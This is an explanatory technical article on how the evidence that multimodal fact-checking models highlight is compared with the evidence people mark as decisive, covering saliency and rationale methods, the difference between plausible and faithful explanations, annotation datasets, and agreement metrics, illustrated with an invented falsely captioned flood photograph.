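# Comparing the evidence highlighted by multimodal fact-checking models with the evidence people find decisive

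## What a fact-checking model highlights, and why matching people is not enough

A multimodal fact-checking model, or verifier, takes a claim and its evidence, which may be text, an image or both, and outputs a verdict such as "supported" or "refuted". Many verifiers also explain the verdict with a highlight, such as a coloured patch over part of a photograph or a few words of the claim in bold. Researchers commonly grade these highlights by comparing them with the regions and phrases that people pick out as the reason for the verdict. This agreement is worth having, but it does not show that the highlighted content produced the verdict. A highlight can match the human choice exactly even when the verdict came from something else in the picture.

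Fact-checkers often deal with images. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023) manually reviewed 9,255 real-world claims for their survey *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* and found that about 29% contained or needed something other than text, most often an image. Some of those images are fakes, but one of the most common and easiest ways to mislead people is to put a false caption under a genuine photograph.

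### The flooded street

In an invented example, a photograph shows a flooded street under a dark sky, with brown water up to the car doors and a row of shops behind. The caption reads "Flooding in Porto this morning, residents say", but one of the shop signs is in Italian. The street is in Italy and the caption is false.

The decisive evidence is the part of the input without which a person's judgement would change or become impossible. Here it is the sign and the phrase "in Porto". The street could be anywhere without the sign, and the sign contradicts the claim only because the claim says "in Porto". (An Italian shop could operate in Porto, but this example assumes that this one does not.) An annotator who has to show the evidence draws a box around the sign and underlines "in Porto", and these selections are called human marks. The verifier outputs "refuted" with a probability of 0.90.

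Akhtar and colleagues sort justifications for a verdict into three kinds. A system can mark the part of the claim that misleads, here the words "in Porto". It can highlight the part of the evidence that it used, here the shop sign. Or it can explain in prose, as a human fact-checker would, that the sign is in Italian, so the photograph does not show Porto. The first two kinds overlap here because the photograph is both part of the claim and the evidence against it. Among existing systems, Akhtar and colleagues find only two groups, those that highlight the input and those that write prose, and few datasets for either.

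### How a highlight comes about

Similar-looking highlights can come from very different calculations. Some methods produce a saliency map, which gives every image patch or word a score. Others produce a rationale, which includes only selected words or regions.

The easiest saliency map to produce uses attention weights. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, updates its internal representation of each word or image patch by taking a weighted average over the others. The network computes these weights anyway, so a developer can read them off and colour the sign according to the weight on its patches. But the weights apply to internal representations, not to the raw input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER*, a benchmark for textual rationales, that the network has already mixed the inputs together by this stage. A high weight at the position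 of "Porto" may therefore be a weight on information from the whole caption.

Gradient methods ask how the score for "refuted" would respond to a tiny change in the input or in an internal layer. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each responding to some kind of visual content. The method

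1. computes the gradient of the chosen score with respect to every cell of every feature map;
2. averages those gradients over each map, which gives the map a single weight;
3. adds the maps together in proportion to their weights and sets negative values to zero.

The method produces a blurry heatmap of the parts of the image that raise the score. For the networks in the original paper, the heatmap has 14 by 14 cells. The score can be for a class of object or for a word in an answer, so the method also works with models that reply in text.

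Plain gradients have a blind spot. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as some input value goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input value of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input made all the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get round this with integrated gradients. They start from a neutral baseline such as a black image, move in a straight line to the real image, and collect the gradients along the way. For pixel i, with value xᵢ in the image and x′ᵢ in the baseline, the attribution is

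(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average gradient of the score with respect to pixel i along the path.

The pixel attributions add up to the score for the image minus the score for the baseline. If the verifier gives "refuted" a score of 0.90 for the flooded street and 0.10 for a black square with the same caption, the attributions add up to exactly 0.80.

Perturbation methods hide parts of the input and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the inside of the network. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 explanation methods into this family and shows that they differ in how they remove a feature, which output they track, and how they reduce the results to one number per feature. The simplest, the occlusion test, blanks out one patch at a time and takes the drop in the score as that patch's importance. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers the image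 with many random masks and gives each pixel the average score over the masks that left it visible.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which also creates many altered copies of one input, but then fits a simple linear model to the verifier's outputs on them. Features with large coefficients count as important. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fit adds uncertainty of its own. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. In principle, it adds features to the input in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output when added.

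The choice of summary matters, especially when a caption contradicts a picture. Suppose the verifier gives "refuted" 0.90 when it has both the sign and "in Porto", but 0.20 when it has only one or neither. Occlusion credits each with the full drop of 0.70, so the two importances add up to twice the effect. The Shapley value gives each 0.35. Neither pair of numbers shows that the two parts work only in combination. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) makes the same criticism of single-word scores in text fact-checking and describes methods that score pairs of words or phrases instead. For the flooded street, the natural explanation is the sign paired with the phrase "in Porto".

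All the methods so far explain a verdict after the network has reached it. Select-then-predict systems choose the evidence first. A selector picks out part of the input and passes only that part to a predictor, which gives the verdict. DeYoung and colleagues therefore count such rationales as faithful by construction.

That guarantee is weaker than it appears, because the selector sees the whole input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe how it can decide the answer from one passage and forward a different one. In the flooded street, a selector could respond to the sky but pass on the sign, while the predictor has learned in training that a sign means "refuted". They also found evidence that the selection can carry a hidden signal. They trained a classifier to guess the system's verdicts on film reviews from only the positions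 of the selected words, with the words themselves removed. It was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, where chance would give 50%, so the strength of the signal varies. The result does not prove that the predictor used the pattern, but it shows that the design makes this possible.

The last type of highlight is a grounding output, a box or word selection that developers train the model to predict, usually from examples that people have marked. The survey by Akhtar and colleagues cites two image-forensics models that learn two tasks together, classifying a picture as manipulated and locating the manipulated region. Because a grounding output is itself a prediction, it doesn't measure what influenced the verdict, though the model may use much of the same network to produce both.

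### Plausibility and faithfulness

Two standards apply to all of these highlights. Plausibility is how well an explanation fits human judgement, usually measured by agreement with the evidence people marked. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what determined the model's output. DeYoung and colleagues note that agreement with human rationales does not establish that the model relied on those rationales.

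In the flooded street example, a verifier can highlight the evidence people would choose while basing its verdict on something else. Suppose that most of the falsely captioned flood pictures in its training data were old storm photographs with dark skies, while most of the correctly captioned ones were pictures residents took on their phones after the rain had stopped. A dark sky then predicts "refuted", and training makes the verifier rely on cues that predict the label. It ends up giving "refuted" to nearly every flood picture with a dark sky. But its grounding output highlights shop signs, because developers trained that output on boxes drawn by annotators, who tended to box shop signs.

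On this photograph the verdict is correct and the box sits squarely on the sign. By any overlap score the match is close to perfect. Now change the input:

| Change to the input | Probability of "refuted" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Cover the sign | 0.89 |
| Replace "Porto" with the name of the Italian town | 0.90 |
| Replace the dark sky with a clear one | 0.25 |

The photograph and the numbers are invented to illustrate a pattern. Hiding the sign hardly changes the output, so the sign has almost no causal importance. The third row is the clearest evidence, because the caption is now true but the verdict has not changed. The box was therefore plausible but not faithful. Saliency maps can fail in a similar way to trained boxes.

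Conversely, an accurate saliency map can score badly on agreement with people. For the same verifier, an accurate map would highlight the sky, where no annotator marked anything, yet it is the one explanation that would have exposed the fault. Petsiuk and colleagues make this argument with a photograph of a car on a road. If the network recognises the car by the road, a map that correctly highlights the road scores lower for extending outside the box that people drew around the car. A low score therefore has at least two possible explanations. Either the map is wrong about the model, or the map is right and the model is using something people would not. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of any empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead.

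Many authors use "plausible" to mean "convincing", but it can also mean "in agreement with human annotations". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which did much to establish the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) follows this definition. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) gives both senses in one sentence and then measures agreement. Sun treats agreement with annotations as a proxy for plausibility, which seems the fairest description, because the two can differ. For example, a heatmap over the floodwater might well persuade a reader who knows no Italian, even though it would have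 no overlap with the human marks.

### Who wants highlights, and what a match would tell them

Fact-checkers want highlights mainly as pointers. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents, who asked for explanations that refer to specific pieces of evidence so they would know where to look and could check for themselves. One in Poland wanted the tool to pick out the telltale frames of a faked video, partly to have something to show readers. Even an unfaithful highlight can serve this purpose. The sign is in Italian, and a fact-checker who follows the box to it can confirm the verdict without trusting the verifier. People do seem to check when they can. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that non-experts judging an AI system's verdicts relied on the underlying evidence in every condition of the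 experiment, though less often when they also had a written explanation. A run of good matches becomes a problem when it leads the fact-checker to trust the tool on the next photograph, where the sky is still dark but the sign is too blurred to read.

A developer draws a different inference. Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on social attribution, describe using highlights in debugging, where they are supposed to show whether a wrong answer came from attending to the wrong part of the input or from mishandling the right part. If the model and people both highlight the sign, that suggests the model mishandled the right part. The developer of the flooded-street verifier would then improve its handling of Italian text and leave its reliance on skies unchanged.

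Faithfulness matters most to an auditor or someone disputing a decision, because they need to know whether the verdict rested on proper grounds. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since it gives the judge no reason for doubt. Asking more people whether the highlight looks right would not help the auditor. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation.

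## What people mark as decisive evidence, and how far they agree

Researchers score a model's highlights by comparing them with human marks, which they can collect in several ways. An annotator can underline words in the claim, draw a box on the photograph, or trace an object's outline to make a pixel mask, which labels every pixel as inside or outside the object. Researchers can also blur the photograph and record which parts the annotator uncovers, track the annotator's eyes, or ask what would change the annotator's mind. These methods measure different things, so they can produce different marks on the same photograph.

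### Uncovering, outlining and looking

The early comparisons of people and models come from visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed crowd workers a blurred image and a question, such as how many players were visible. The workers sharpened the parts they needed by rubbing the mouse over them.

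The researchers tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers had to find the answer themselves and often stopped too early. For example, someone who had sharpened two players might answer "two" and never find the third. In the second, workers also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little of the image as possible while leaving enough for somebody else to answer. In the third, they saw the sharp original as well. New people then tried to answer from the partly sharpened images. Their accuracy was 75.2%, 78.7% and 71.2% for the three versions, against 80.0% with the original image, so the marks from the second version were almost as useful as the whole image. The study collected maps for nearly 60,000 question-image pairs.

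Das and colleagues compared these maps with the attention maps of two leading models of the time. They shrank each map to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells by weight, and correlated the rankings, so that 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Maps from different people correlated at 0.623 on average, while the best model's maps correlated with the human ones at 0.264. A map predicting where people look when they have no question to answer did better than the model, at 0.497. Much of that correlation arose because both the gaze map and the human maps favour the centre of the picture. When Das and colleagues excluded the human maps that correlated positively with a plain central blob, the model scored 0.114 and the gaze map −0.063. The models are long obsolete, but a highlight on a photograph can still score well because it is in the centre.

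Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, objected that people who uncover a blurred image also uncover parts that turn out not to matter. They objected to eye tracking for a similar reason: someone looking for a restaurant's name may look at other buildings first. Their annotators saw the unblurred image with the question and the correct answer, and outlined whatever "most prominently" justified that answer. Three people marked each image. One dataset used questions about images and the other used activities, such as mowing a lawn.

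Park and colleagues also built a model that answers, then writes a sentence of justification and produces a map to go with it. They trained it on written justifications, never on outlines. The explanation map matched the human outlines more closely than the attention map the model used for answering. Its rank correlation with the outlines was 0.342 for questions and 0.393 for activities, compared with 0.221 and 0.010 for the attention map. An earlier version of the paper, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), points out that a model may use different evidence when it decides and when it justifies, and that people's explanations do not always match their initial reasoning either. An outline drawn after the fact shows how a person justifies the answer, and may be a poor record of how that person reached it.

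Eye tracking gives a closer view of how people reach an answer. In *AiR*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) had 20 people in headsets read a question, look at an image for three seconds and then answer. People fixed their eyes on about the same number of points per trial whether they answered correctly (10.12) or incorrectly (10.27), but they looked more at the objects the question depended on when they answered correctly. In the extended version, *Attention in Reasoning* (2022), the gaze of half the viewers predicted where the other half looked with a score of 0.895, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each half pools several people, so two individuals would probably agree less.

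Gaze also reflects searching and ordinary reading. In an experiment in *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021), 55 people read 108 news headlines and looked less at the false ones than at the true ones. This difference probably doesn't mean that the false headlines held less evidence about their truth.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely relevant

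The instructions also determine whether an annotator looks for necessary, sufficient or relevant evidence. A part of the input is necessary if the verdict would no longer hold without it. A set of parts is sufficient if a person could reach the verdict from those parts alone. A part is relevant if it bears on the claim, even if the verdict doesn't depend on it.

In the flooded street example, the Italian shop sign is necessary, and together with the words "in Porto" it is sufficient. Now suppose the cars in the water have legible Italian number plates, which would place the street in Italy just as well as the sign does.

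| Instruction to the annotator | Marks with the sign only | Marks with the sign and the plates |
|---|---|---|
| Mark each part you could not do without | Sign, "in Porto" | "in Porto" |
| Mark the least that would be enough | Sign, "in Porto" | "in Porto" with either the sign or a plate |
| Mark everything that bears on the claim | Sign, water, "Flooding in Porto" | Sign, plates, water, "Flooding in Porto" |

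The sign and the plates each identify the location, so no single part of the photograph is necessary. An annotator who follows the first instruction strictly will mark nothing. An annotator looking for the smallest sufficient evidence has to choose between the two clues, and two careful people may choose differently. The water is only relevant, since it shows that there was a flood but not that it happened somewhere other than Porto.

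The occlusion test has the same problem when applied to models. If either clue alone is enough for a verifier, hiding one at a time leaves its output unchanged, and both clues get an importance of zero.

Das and colleagues raised a version of this problem at the end of their paper. Any region that contains a sufficient region is also sufficient, so sufficiency alone doesn't limit the size of a mark. Necessity doesn't work as a test for individual pixels, because people can usually still answer with a random scattering of pixels, or a few letters of the shop sign, blacked out. Whole objects and phrases seem better units, though Das and colleagues left the choice open.

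*Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) applies the idea of necessity to whole images. Two annotators looked at 112 images that accompanied written evidence about a claim. They labelled an image necessary if it gave unique information needed to judge the claim, and unnecessary if it was irrelevant or repeated the text. They found 32 necessary and 80 unnecessary, with high agreement (a Krippendorff's α of 0.809, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This proportion is weak evidence about images in general, because the researchers chose only cases where adding the image had changed whether a model's verdict was correct. An image that could settle a claim by itself could also still be labelled unnecessary, because the text settled the claim too.

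### What the fact-checking datasets contain

Most datasets of real image-and-text claims have no marks on image regions. *RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collects social-media posts through articles by the fact-checking site Snopes. Reviewers manually checked 100 articles and gave each image a single label. They judged 87% of the images to be direct evidence and 8% irrelevant, which leaves about 5% for the middle category, contextual evidence.

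An image counts as "direct" evidence when the post presents it as visual proof of its claim, whether or not the claim is true. A picture of a $1,000 bill bearing Grover Cleveland's face is direct evidence for the claim that he appeared on one, while a picture of Nancy Pelosi is only contextual for the claim that she removed a sign from the House chamber. The flooded street would count as direct despite its false caption, but the label would not identify the shop sign. The 87% is probably also higher than it would be for real-world posts, because Xu and colleagues had already filtered out claims in which the image played no meaningful part.

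*AVerImaTeC* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,297 real claims. Annotators turned the reasoning in a fact-checking article into questions and answers, most of them backed by a web page published before the claim. For the flooded street, one question might be where the photograph first appeared, with a link to an Italian local newspaper as the answer. A new annotator, who had not seen the article, then gave a verdict from these pairs alone. About 15% of claims went back for more evidence because this verdict differed from the earlier one, and the researchers discarded around 7% because the verdicts still conflicted. Like giving partly sharpened images to a new group, this tests whether the evidence is sufficient for people, but it does not show whether any one pair was necessary.

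A second team then annotated 100 of the claims again. Cao and colleagues report agreement on the verdict as κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two reported values for agreement on verdicts, 0.742 and 0.450, come from the same annotations. The higher value is calculated as if the four possible verdicts were equally likely, which puts chance agreement at 25%. The lower one, Fleiss' κ, estimates chance agreement from how often annotators actually use each verdict. Most of the claims are false, so two people who nearly always answered "refuted" would often agree without reading anything. The higher value implies that annotators gave the same verdict about 81% of the time, and the lower one then implies chance agreement of roughly 65%. For the evidence, the second team recovered 74.7% of the original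 question-and-answer pairs, and the original set covered 67.2% of the second team's pairs.

For a student thesis, 26 annotators answered a more direct question about dependence on the image. They made 260 judgements on whether posts were worth checking, not whether they were true, and said whether they would judge differently without the image. They said yes for 64% of the judgements that a post was worth checking and for 46% of the rest. These are the annotators' predictions about themselves, since they always saw the image. They agreed poorly on what was worth checking, with an overall Fleiss' κ of 0.15. The question was about the whole image, so this dataset has no region marks either.

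*M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs claims about scientific figures with written explanations. A model generated the explanations, and experts checked samples of them. *A New Dataset and Benchmark for Grounding Multimodal Misinformation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does include region marks. For each of the 2,044 short videos in its GroundLie360 collection, two annotators marked false or unsupported words and the start and end of edited passages, and drew boxes around computer-generated content.

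| Dataset | Region marks | What people recorded | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW-Post, Xu and colleagues | None | Role of the whole image | Reviewers settled differences by discussion |
| AVerImaTeC, Cao and colleagues | None | Questions, answers and web sources | Verdict: κ 0.742, or 0.450 by Fleiss' method |
| M2-Verify, Ansari and colleagues | None | Verdicts, and ratings of written explanations | Verdict: 79.6% in general science, 65.4% in medicine |
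| GroundLie360, Yang and colleagues | Boxes, for computer-generated content only | Words and time spans as well | Average overlap: 0.98 for boxes, 0.84 for time spans, 0.74 for words |

The overlap in the last row is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area or words that both people marked divided by everything that either marked. The GroundLie360 marks show where the falsehood is, which may not be where the evidence against it is. If the flooded street were a video, the annotators would mark "in Porto" in the title but draw no box round the sign, because the sign is genuine. Records of planted edits in photographs have the same limitation, but radiologists' marks on X-rays outline the finding itself.

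### Evidence outside the post

In many cases the picture contains nothing to mark. Fact-checkers used reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a photograph, for 50% to 67% of the claims in AVerImaTeC, depending on the part of the dataset. They analysed the image itself for only 20% to 24% of claims and worked out the location for about 5%. The flooded street is an unusually easy case because the picture includes a helpful sign.

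One claim in the dataset is that a photograph shows Kamala Harris with her parents. The picture dates from 2016, but her mother died in 2009. Both facts come from other sources, and a box drawn on the photograph could not show the conflict between them. RW-Post includes a photograph that supposedly shows 26 corrupt politicians in China shortly before their execution. The decisive evidence is the original caption in the Getty Images archive, which identifies them as convicted criminals at a sentencing rally in Wenzhou in 2004.

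Xu and colleagues also measured how much the outside evidence helps a model. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, different parts of each case and scored its verdicts out of 100 with weighted F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. It scored 25.4 with the text alone, 30.7 with the text and image, 85.1 with the text and outside evidence, and 84.5 with all three. The evidence came from the same articles that supplied the correct verdicts, which surely makes the task easier. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that most of these posts did not contain what was needed to judge them.

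When nothing in a photograph settles the claim, an annotator who has to mark a region will probably box the people or whatever else stands out. A verifier that highlights the same people then gets a high score for finding the subject of the picture. Annotators therefore need the option of saying that the image contains no decisive evidence.

### What disagreement does to a score

Suppose that in the two-clue version of the flooded street, half of all annotators box the sign and half box the number plates, while a verifier highlights exactly the sign. The highlight's IoU is 1 against annotators who boxed the sign and 0 against the rest. Over many photographs like this, with one annotator each, the average is 0.5, although nothing is wrong with the highlights. More photographs would make the average steadier but would not raise it. Merging all the annotators' marks doesn't help much, because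 the highlight then misses the plates every time. Accepting a match with any one annotator solves this case, but it also accepts marks that only a careless annotator would make.

A model's score should therefore be reported alongside the level of agreement between people. In the study by Das and colleagues, a model scoring 0.6 would have matched a person about as well as another person did. This comparison requires marks from more than one person. *VISTA* (2024) recorded eye movements while people described images aloud, but only one participant viewed each image. If a model's map differs from one of *VISTA*'s 508 maps, the cause could be the model or that viewer's habits.

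Agreement figures from different tasks are hard to compare. Annotators marking words in tweets about crises reached a Fleiss' κ of 0.71, which is on a different scale from the 0.74 overlap for words in GroundLie360. The 0.98 for boxes may be partly due to fully synthetic videos, where the correct box is the whole frame. People may also agree partly because they share a tendency to favour the centre of an image, since the human maps in the Das study correlated at 0.458 with a plain central blob.

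People sometimes disagree about the verdict itself. In M2-Verify, pairs of experts judged claims about figures without seeing the official answer. In medicine, they gave the same verdict 65.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from flipping a coin between the two possible verdicts. Experts who reach opposite verdicts are unlikely to mark the same evidence as decisive.

Written evidence has the same problem. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), competing systems had to give a verdict and the evidence for it. A correct verdict counted only if the system had also recovered enough of the annotators' evidence. The winning system scored 0.5455 and the organisers' baseline 0.1136. The organisers supplied a collection of web pages that deliberately included other evidence that could lead to the verdict, but they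 gave credit only for evidence the annotators had recorded. A system that correctly refuted the flooded-street claim using Porto's weather records could therefore get no credit when the annotators had used an earlier copy of the photograph. However, the organisers set the evidence threshold low, at 0.3, so one match is enough for a claim with three recorded pieces of evidence.

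## How agreement between highlights and human marks is scored

Human marks and highlights can be selections of patches or words, or maps that give every patch or word a number. The right measure depends on which forms are being compared. For text, much current practice goes back to ERASER, in which DeYoung and colleagues gathered seven datasets with human rationales and proposed separate measures for agreement with people and for faithfulness. They borrowed one of the agreement measures, IoU, from computer vision, so it can be calculated the same way for image patches and words.

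### Comparing two selections

Lay a grid of 16 by 16 patches over the flooded-street photograph, which makes 256 patches. The annotator marks the Italian sign, a strip two patches high and eight wide. This time the verifier's highlight is less exact than before. It is a square of five by five patches, covering 10 of the sign's 16 patches and 15 patches of wall and sky. Four measures follow from these counts:

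- Precision is the share of the highlight that the person also marked: 10/25 = 0.40.
- Recall is the share of the human mark that the highlight covers: 10/16 = 0.63.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.49.
- IoU is the overlap divided by everything that either side selected: 10/31 = 0.32.

For a single image, F1 and IoU can each be calculated from the other, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). IoU is lower unless the match is perfect or there is no overlap, in which case the two are equal. Researchers often count a highlight as a match only if its IoU is above 0.5, which is the same as an F1 above 0.67, and by that rule the verifier's highlight does not match the sign.

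Counting the patches on which the two sides agree gives misleading results when marks are small, though it would be simpler. The verifier and the annotator agree on 235 of the 256 patches (92%), but a verifier that highlighted nothing would agree on 240 (94%). In *BAGEL*, a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) object to the word "accuracy" because a highlight can resemble a human rationale without reflecting how the model reached its verdict.

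In the caption, the person underlines "in Porto" and the verifier highlights "Flooding", "Porto" and "morning". Only "Porto" appears in both, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, F1 is 0.40 and IoU is 0.25.

ERASER also has a stricter score, IoU-based F1, which compares whole phrases. A highlighted phrase matches if its IoU with some human phrase exceeds 0.5, and F1 is computed from these matches. Here "Porto" has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with "in Porto", so they don't match and the score is 0. If the rule were "at least 0.5", one of the three highlighted phrases would match and the only human phrase would be found, giving an F1 of 0.50. Captions contain many short phrases, which make the score this sensitive to the threshold.

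All of these measures treat the human marks as complete, so a highlight on good evidence that the annotator left out, such as the number plates, counts as an error. DeYoung and colleagues warn that the rationales in their datasets are generally sufficient for the verdict but do not necessarily include all the evidence. For some of the datasets, they collected more complete marks.

### Scoring graded highlights

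A saliency map gives scores without marking a boundary, so computing precision or IoU requires choosing a cut-off. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids that choice by using every cut-off. Suppose the human mark in the caption is "in Porto", and the verifier scores "Porto" highest, followed by "Flooding", "morning" and "in". Precision is 1 after the first word, which covers half of the human mark, and 2/4 after the fourth, which covers the other half. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at these two points, which gives (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. With a cut-off after three words, the same verifier got an F1 of 0.40.

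The score expected by chance varies greatly between datasets. In ERASER, random word scores got an AUPRC of 0.244 on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against source texts, and 0.014 on long reports of clinical trials, where the marked words are a tiny part of the document. On FEVER, attention weights scored 0.235 and gradients 0.232, so neither agreed with people better than random scores did. LIME scored 0.291.

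The pointing game is much less strict. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) take the highest point of a map and count a hit if it falls on the object that people marked or within 15 pixels of it. The score is hits / (hits + misses), averaged over object types. If the verifier's highest patch lies on the sign, it scores a hit, wherever the other 24 highlighted patches are.

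This tolerance can reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their method, one of which sharpened the map for an object such as "elephant" by subtracting a map for "not an elephant". With the same type of network, the sharpened version pointed correctly 85.1% of the time on a set of everyday photographs, and the plain version 79.3%. On another set of images, the task was to draw a box round the main object with an IoU of at least 0.5, and the sharpened version failed on 57.0% of images while the plain one failed on 38.7%. The sharpened maps tended to pick out the most distinctive part of an object, which helps with pointing but makes it harder to draw a box round the whole object.

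A third option is to add up the saliency inside the human mark and divide by the total:

share inside the mark = saliency on marked patches / saliency on all patches

If 30% of the verifier's saliency lies on the sign, the share is 0.30. A map that gave every patch the same value would score 0.06, because the sign covers 16 of the 256 patches. Studies of chest X-rays use this measure under various names. *PSF-Med* (2026) calls it coverage when the saliency consists of attention weights, and warns that it is an imperfect proxy for whether the model used the evidence.

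### Comparing whole maps

When the human record is also a map, from eye tracking or from uncovering a blurred picture, researchers can compare the two maps patch by patch. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues analyse eight ways to do this in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016). Pᵢ is the model's value at patch i, and Qᵢ is the human value.

- Pearson correlation is the covariance of P and Q divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1.
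- Rank correlation is the same calculation on the ranks of the patches instead of their values.
- Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) is the average of (Pᵢ − mean of P) / (standard deviation of P) over the places where people looked. Chance is 0, and a score of 1 means that people looked at places one standard deviation above the map's average.
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of Qᵢ × log(Qᵢ / Pᵢ), with each map scaled to add up to 1. Identical maps score 0, and higher is worse.

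Treating the flooded-street highlight as a map of ones and zeros, and the marked patches as the places where the person looked, gives a Pearson correlation of 0.46 and an NSS of 1.78. The KL divergence is infinite because six of the patches the person marked have a value of zero in the verifier's map. In practice, researchers add a tiny constant to prevent this, but the constant then strongly affects the score. If the verifier spreads 5% of its saliency evenly over the rest of the picture, the divergence is 2.44, and if it spreads only 1%, the divergence is 3.01. A map with the same value everywhere scores 2.77, which is better than the second verifier's score even though that verifier found most of the sign. KL divergence suits cases where missing any evidence is a serious fault, whereas Pearson correlation treats missed and wrongly highlighted patches alike.

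Different measures can therefore favour different models. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, asked several VLMs to predict where people would look in scenes that might contain hazards. Gemini Pro came out best on three of four measures, but GPT-4o was closest to people on KL divergence. (These maps were grounding outputs, since the models produced them on request.)

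Das and colleagues chose rank correlation for their study of visual questions because it ignores how concentrated a map is, which a developer can change with one setting. But this means that a map too flat to use as a highlight can still score well. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four captioning models on the same data and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 people. The two models with an older type of text generator, the LSTM, reached 81% to 89% of the correlation between one person and another, while the two with transformers reached 47% to 74%. Yet the LSTM maps were almost flat, covering the equivalent of 195 out of 196 patches, where human gaze covered about 18 or 26 depending on the task. They scored well because their faint differences were in roughly the right order, which is all that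 rank correlation measures.

### Cut-offs, size and the middle of the picture

The highlight of 25 patches came from keeping the top 10% of a saliency map. Other cut-offs on the same map, again with invented numbers, give very different results:

| Share of patches kept | Patches | On the sign | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 12 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
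| Top 10% | 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Top 20% | 51 | 14 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Top 50% | 128 | 16 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

At 5% the verifier passes the usual threshold of 0.5, and at 10% it fails, although neither the verifier nor its map has changed. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) therefore reports rival methods twice, once with the cut-off at the 90th percentile and once with whichever of 11 cut-offs gave the best average IoU on 144 separate questions. For text, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) averages the IoU-based F1 over 19 cut-offs. It also reports a version that keeps as many words as the person marked. In the flooded street example, that would mean keeping 16 patches, and if 10 of them were on the sign, the IoU would be 0.45. Matching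 the size is a fair way to test the map, but it overstates how well the product would perform, since a verifier in use does not have a person's marks to match.

Small evidence is harder to match than large evidence. If a perfect highlight of the sign is shifted up by one row, half of it misses the sign and the IoU falls from 1 to 0.33. If the annotator had marked a whole shopfront of eight by eight patches, the same shift would only lower the IoU to 0.78. A model that is equally imprecise everywhere will therefore score lower on datasets where the decisive evidence is a sign or a number plate. This difference is lost in averages over mixed sizes, so it would help if more papers reported scores for small marks separately.

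A program can also score well by always highlighting the middle of the picture. If the sign hangs near the centre of the photograph, highlighting the central five-by-five square can cover 10 of the sign's patches, as many as the verifier covers, without analysing the image. Zhang and colleagues tested this shortcut in the pointing game. Always pointing at the centre hit the right object 69.5% of the time on their set of everyday photographs and 27.7% on a more crowded set. On one network, layer-wise relevance propagation, an established explanation method, scored 68.1% on the everyday photographs, slightly less than the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results on a harder subset, in which the object filled less than a quarter of the image and something else was present to distract. The shortcut's score fell to 42.6% on that subset.

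### Chance and the human ceiling

A score is hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling. The simplest floor is the score of a random highlight of the same size. If 25 of the 256 patches are chosen at random, on average 25 × 16/256, or about 1.6, will fall on the sign. The verifier's 10 is more than six times that. The IoU expected by chance is about 0.04, compared with the verifier's 0.32. If the person had marked half the photograph, a random highlight would have an average precision of 0.50, so a precision that looks good could be no better than chance.

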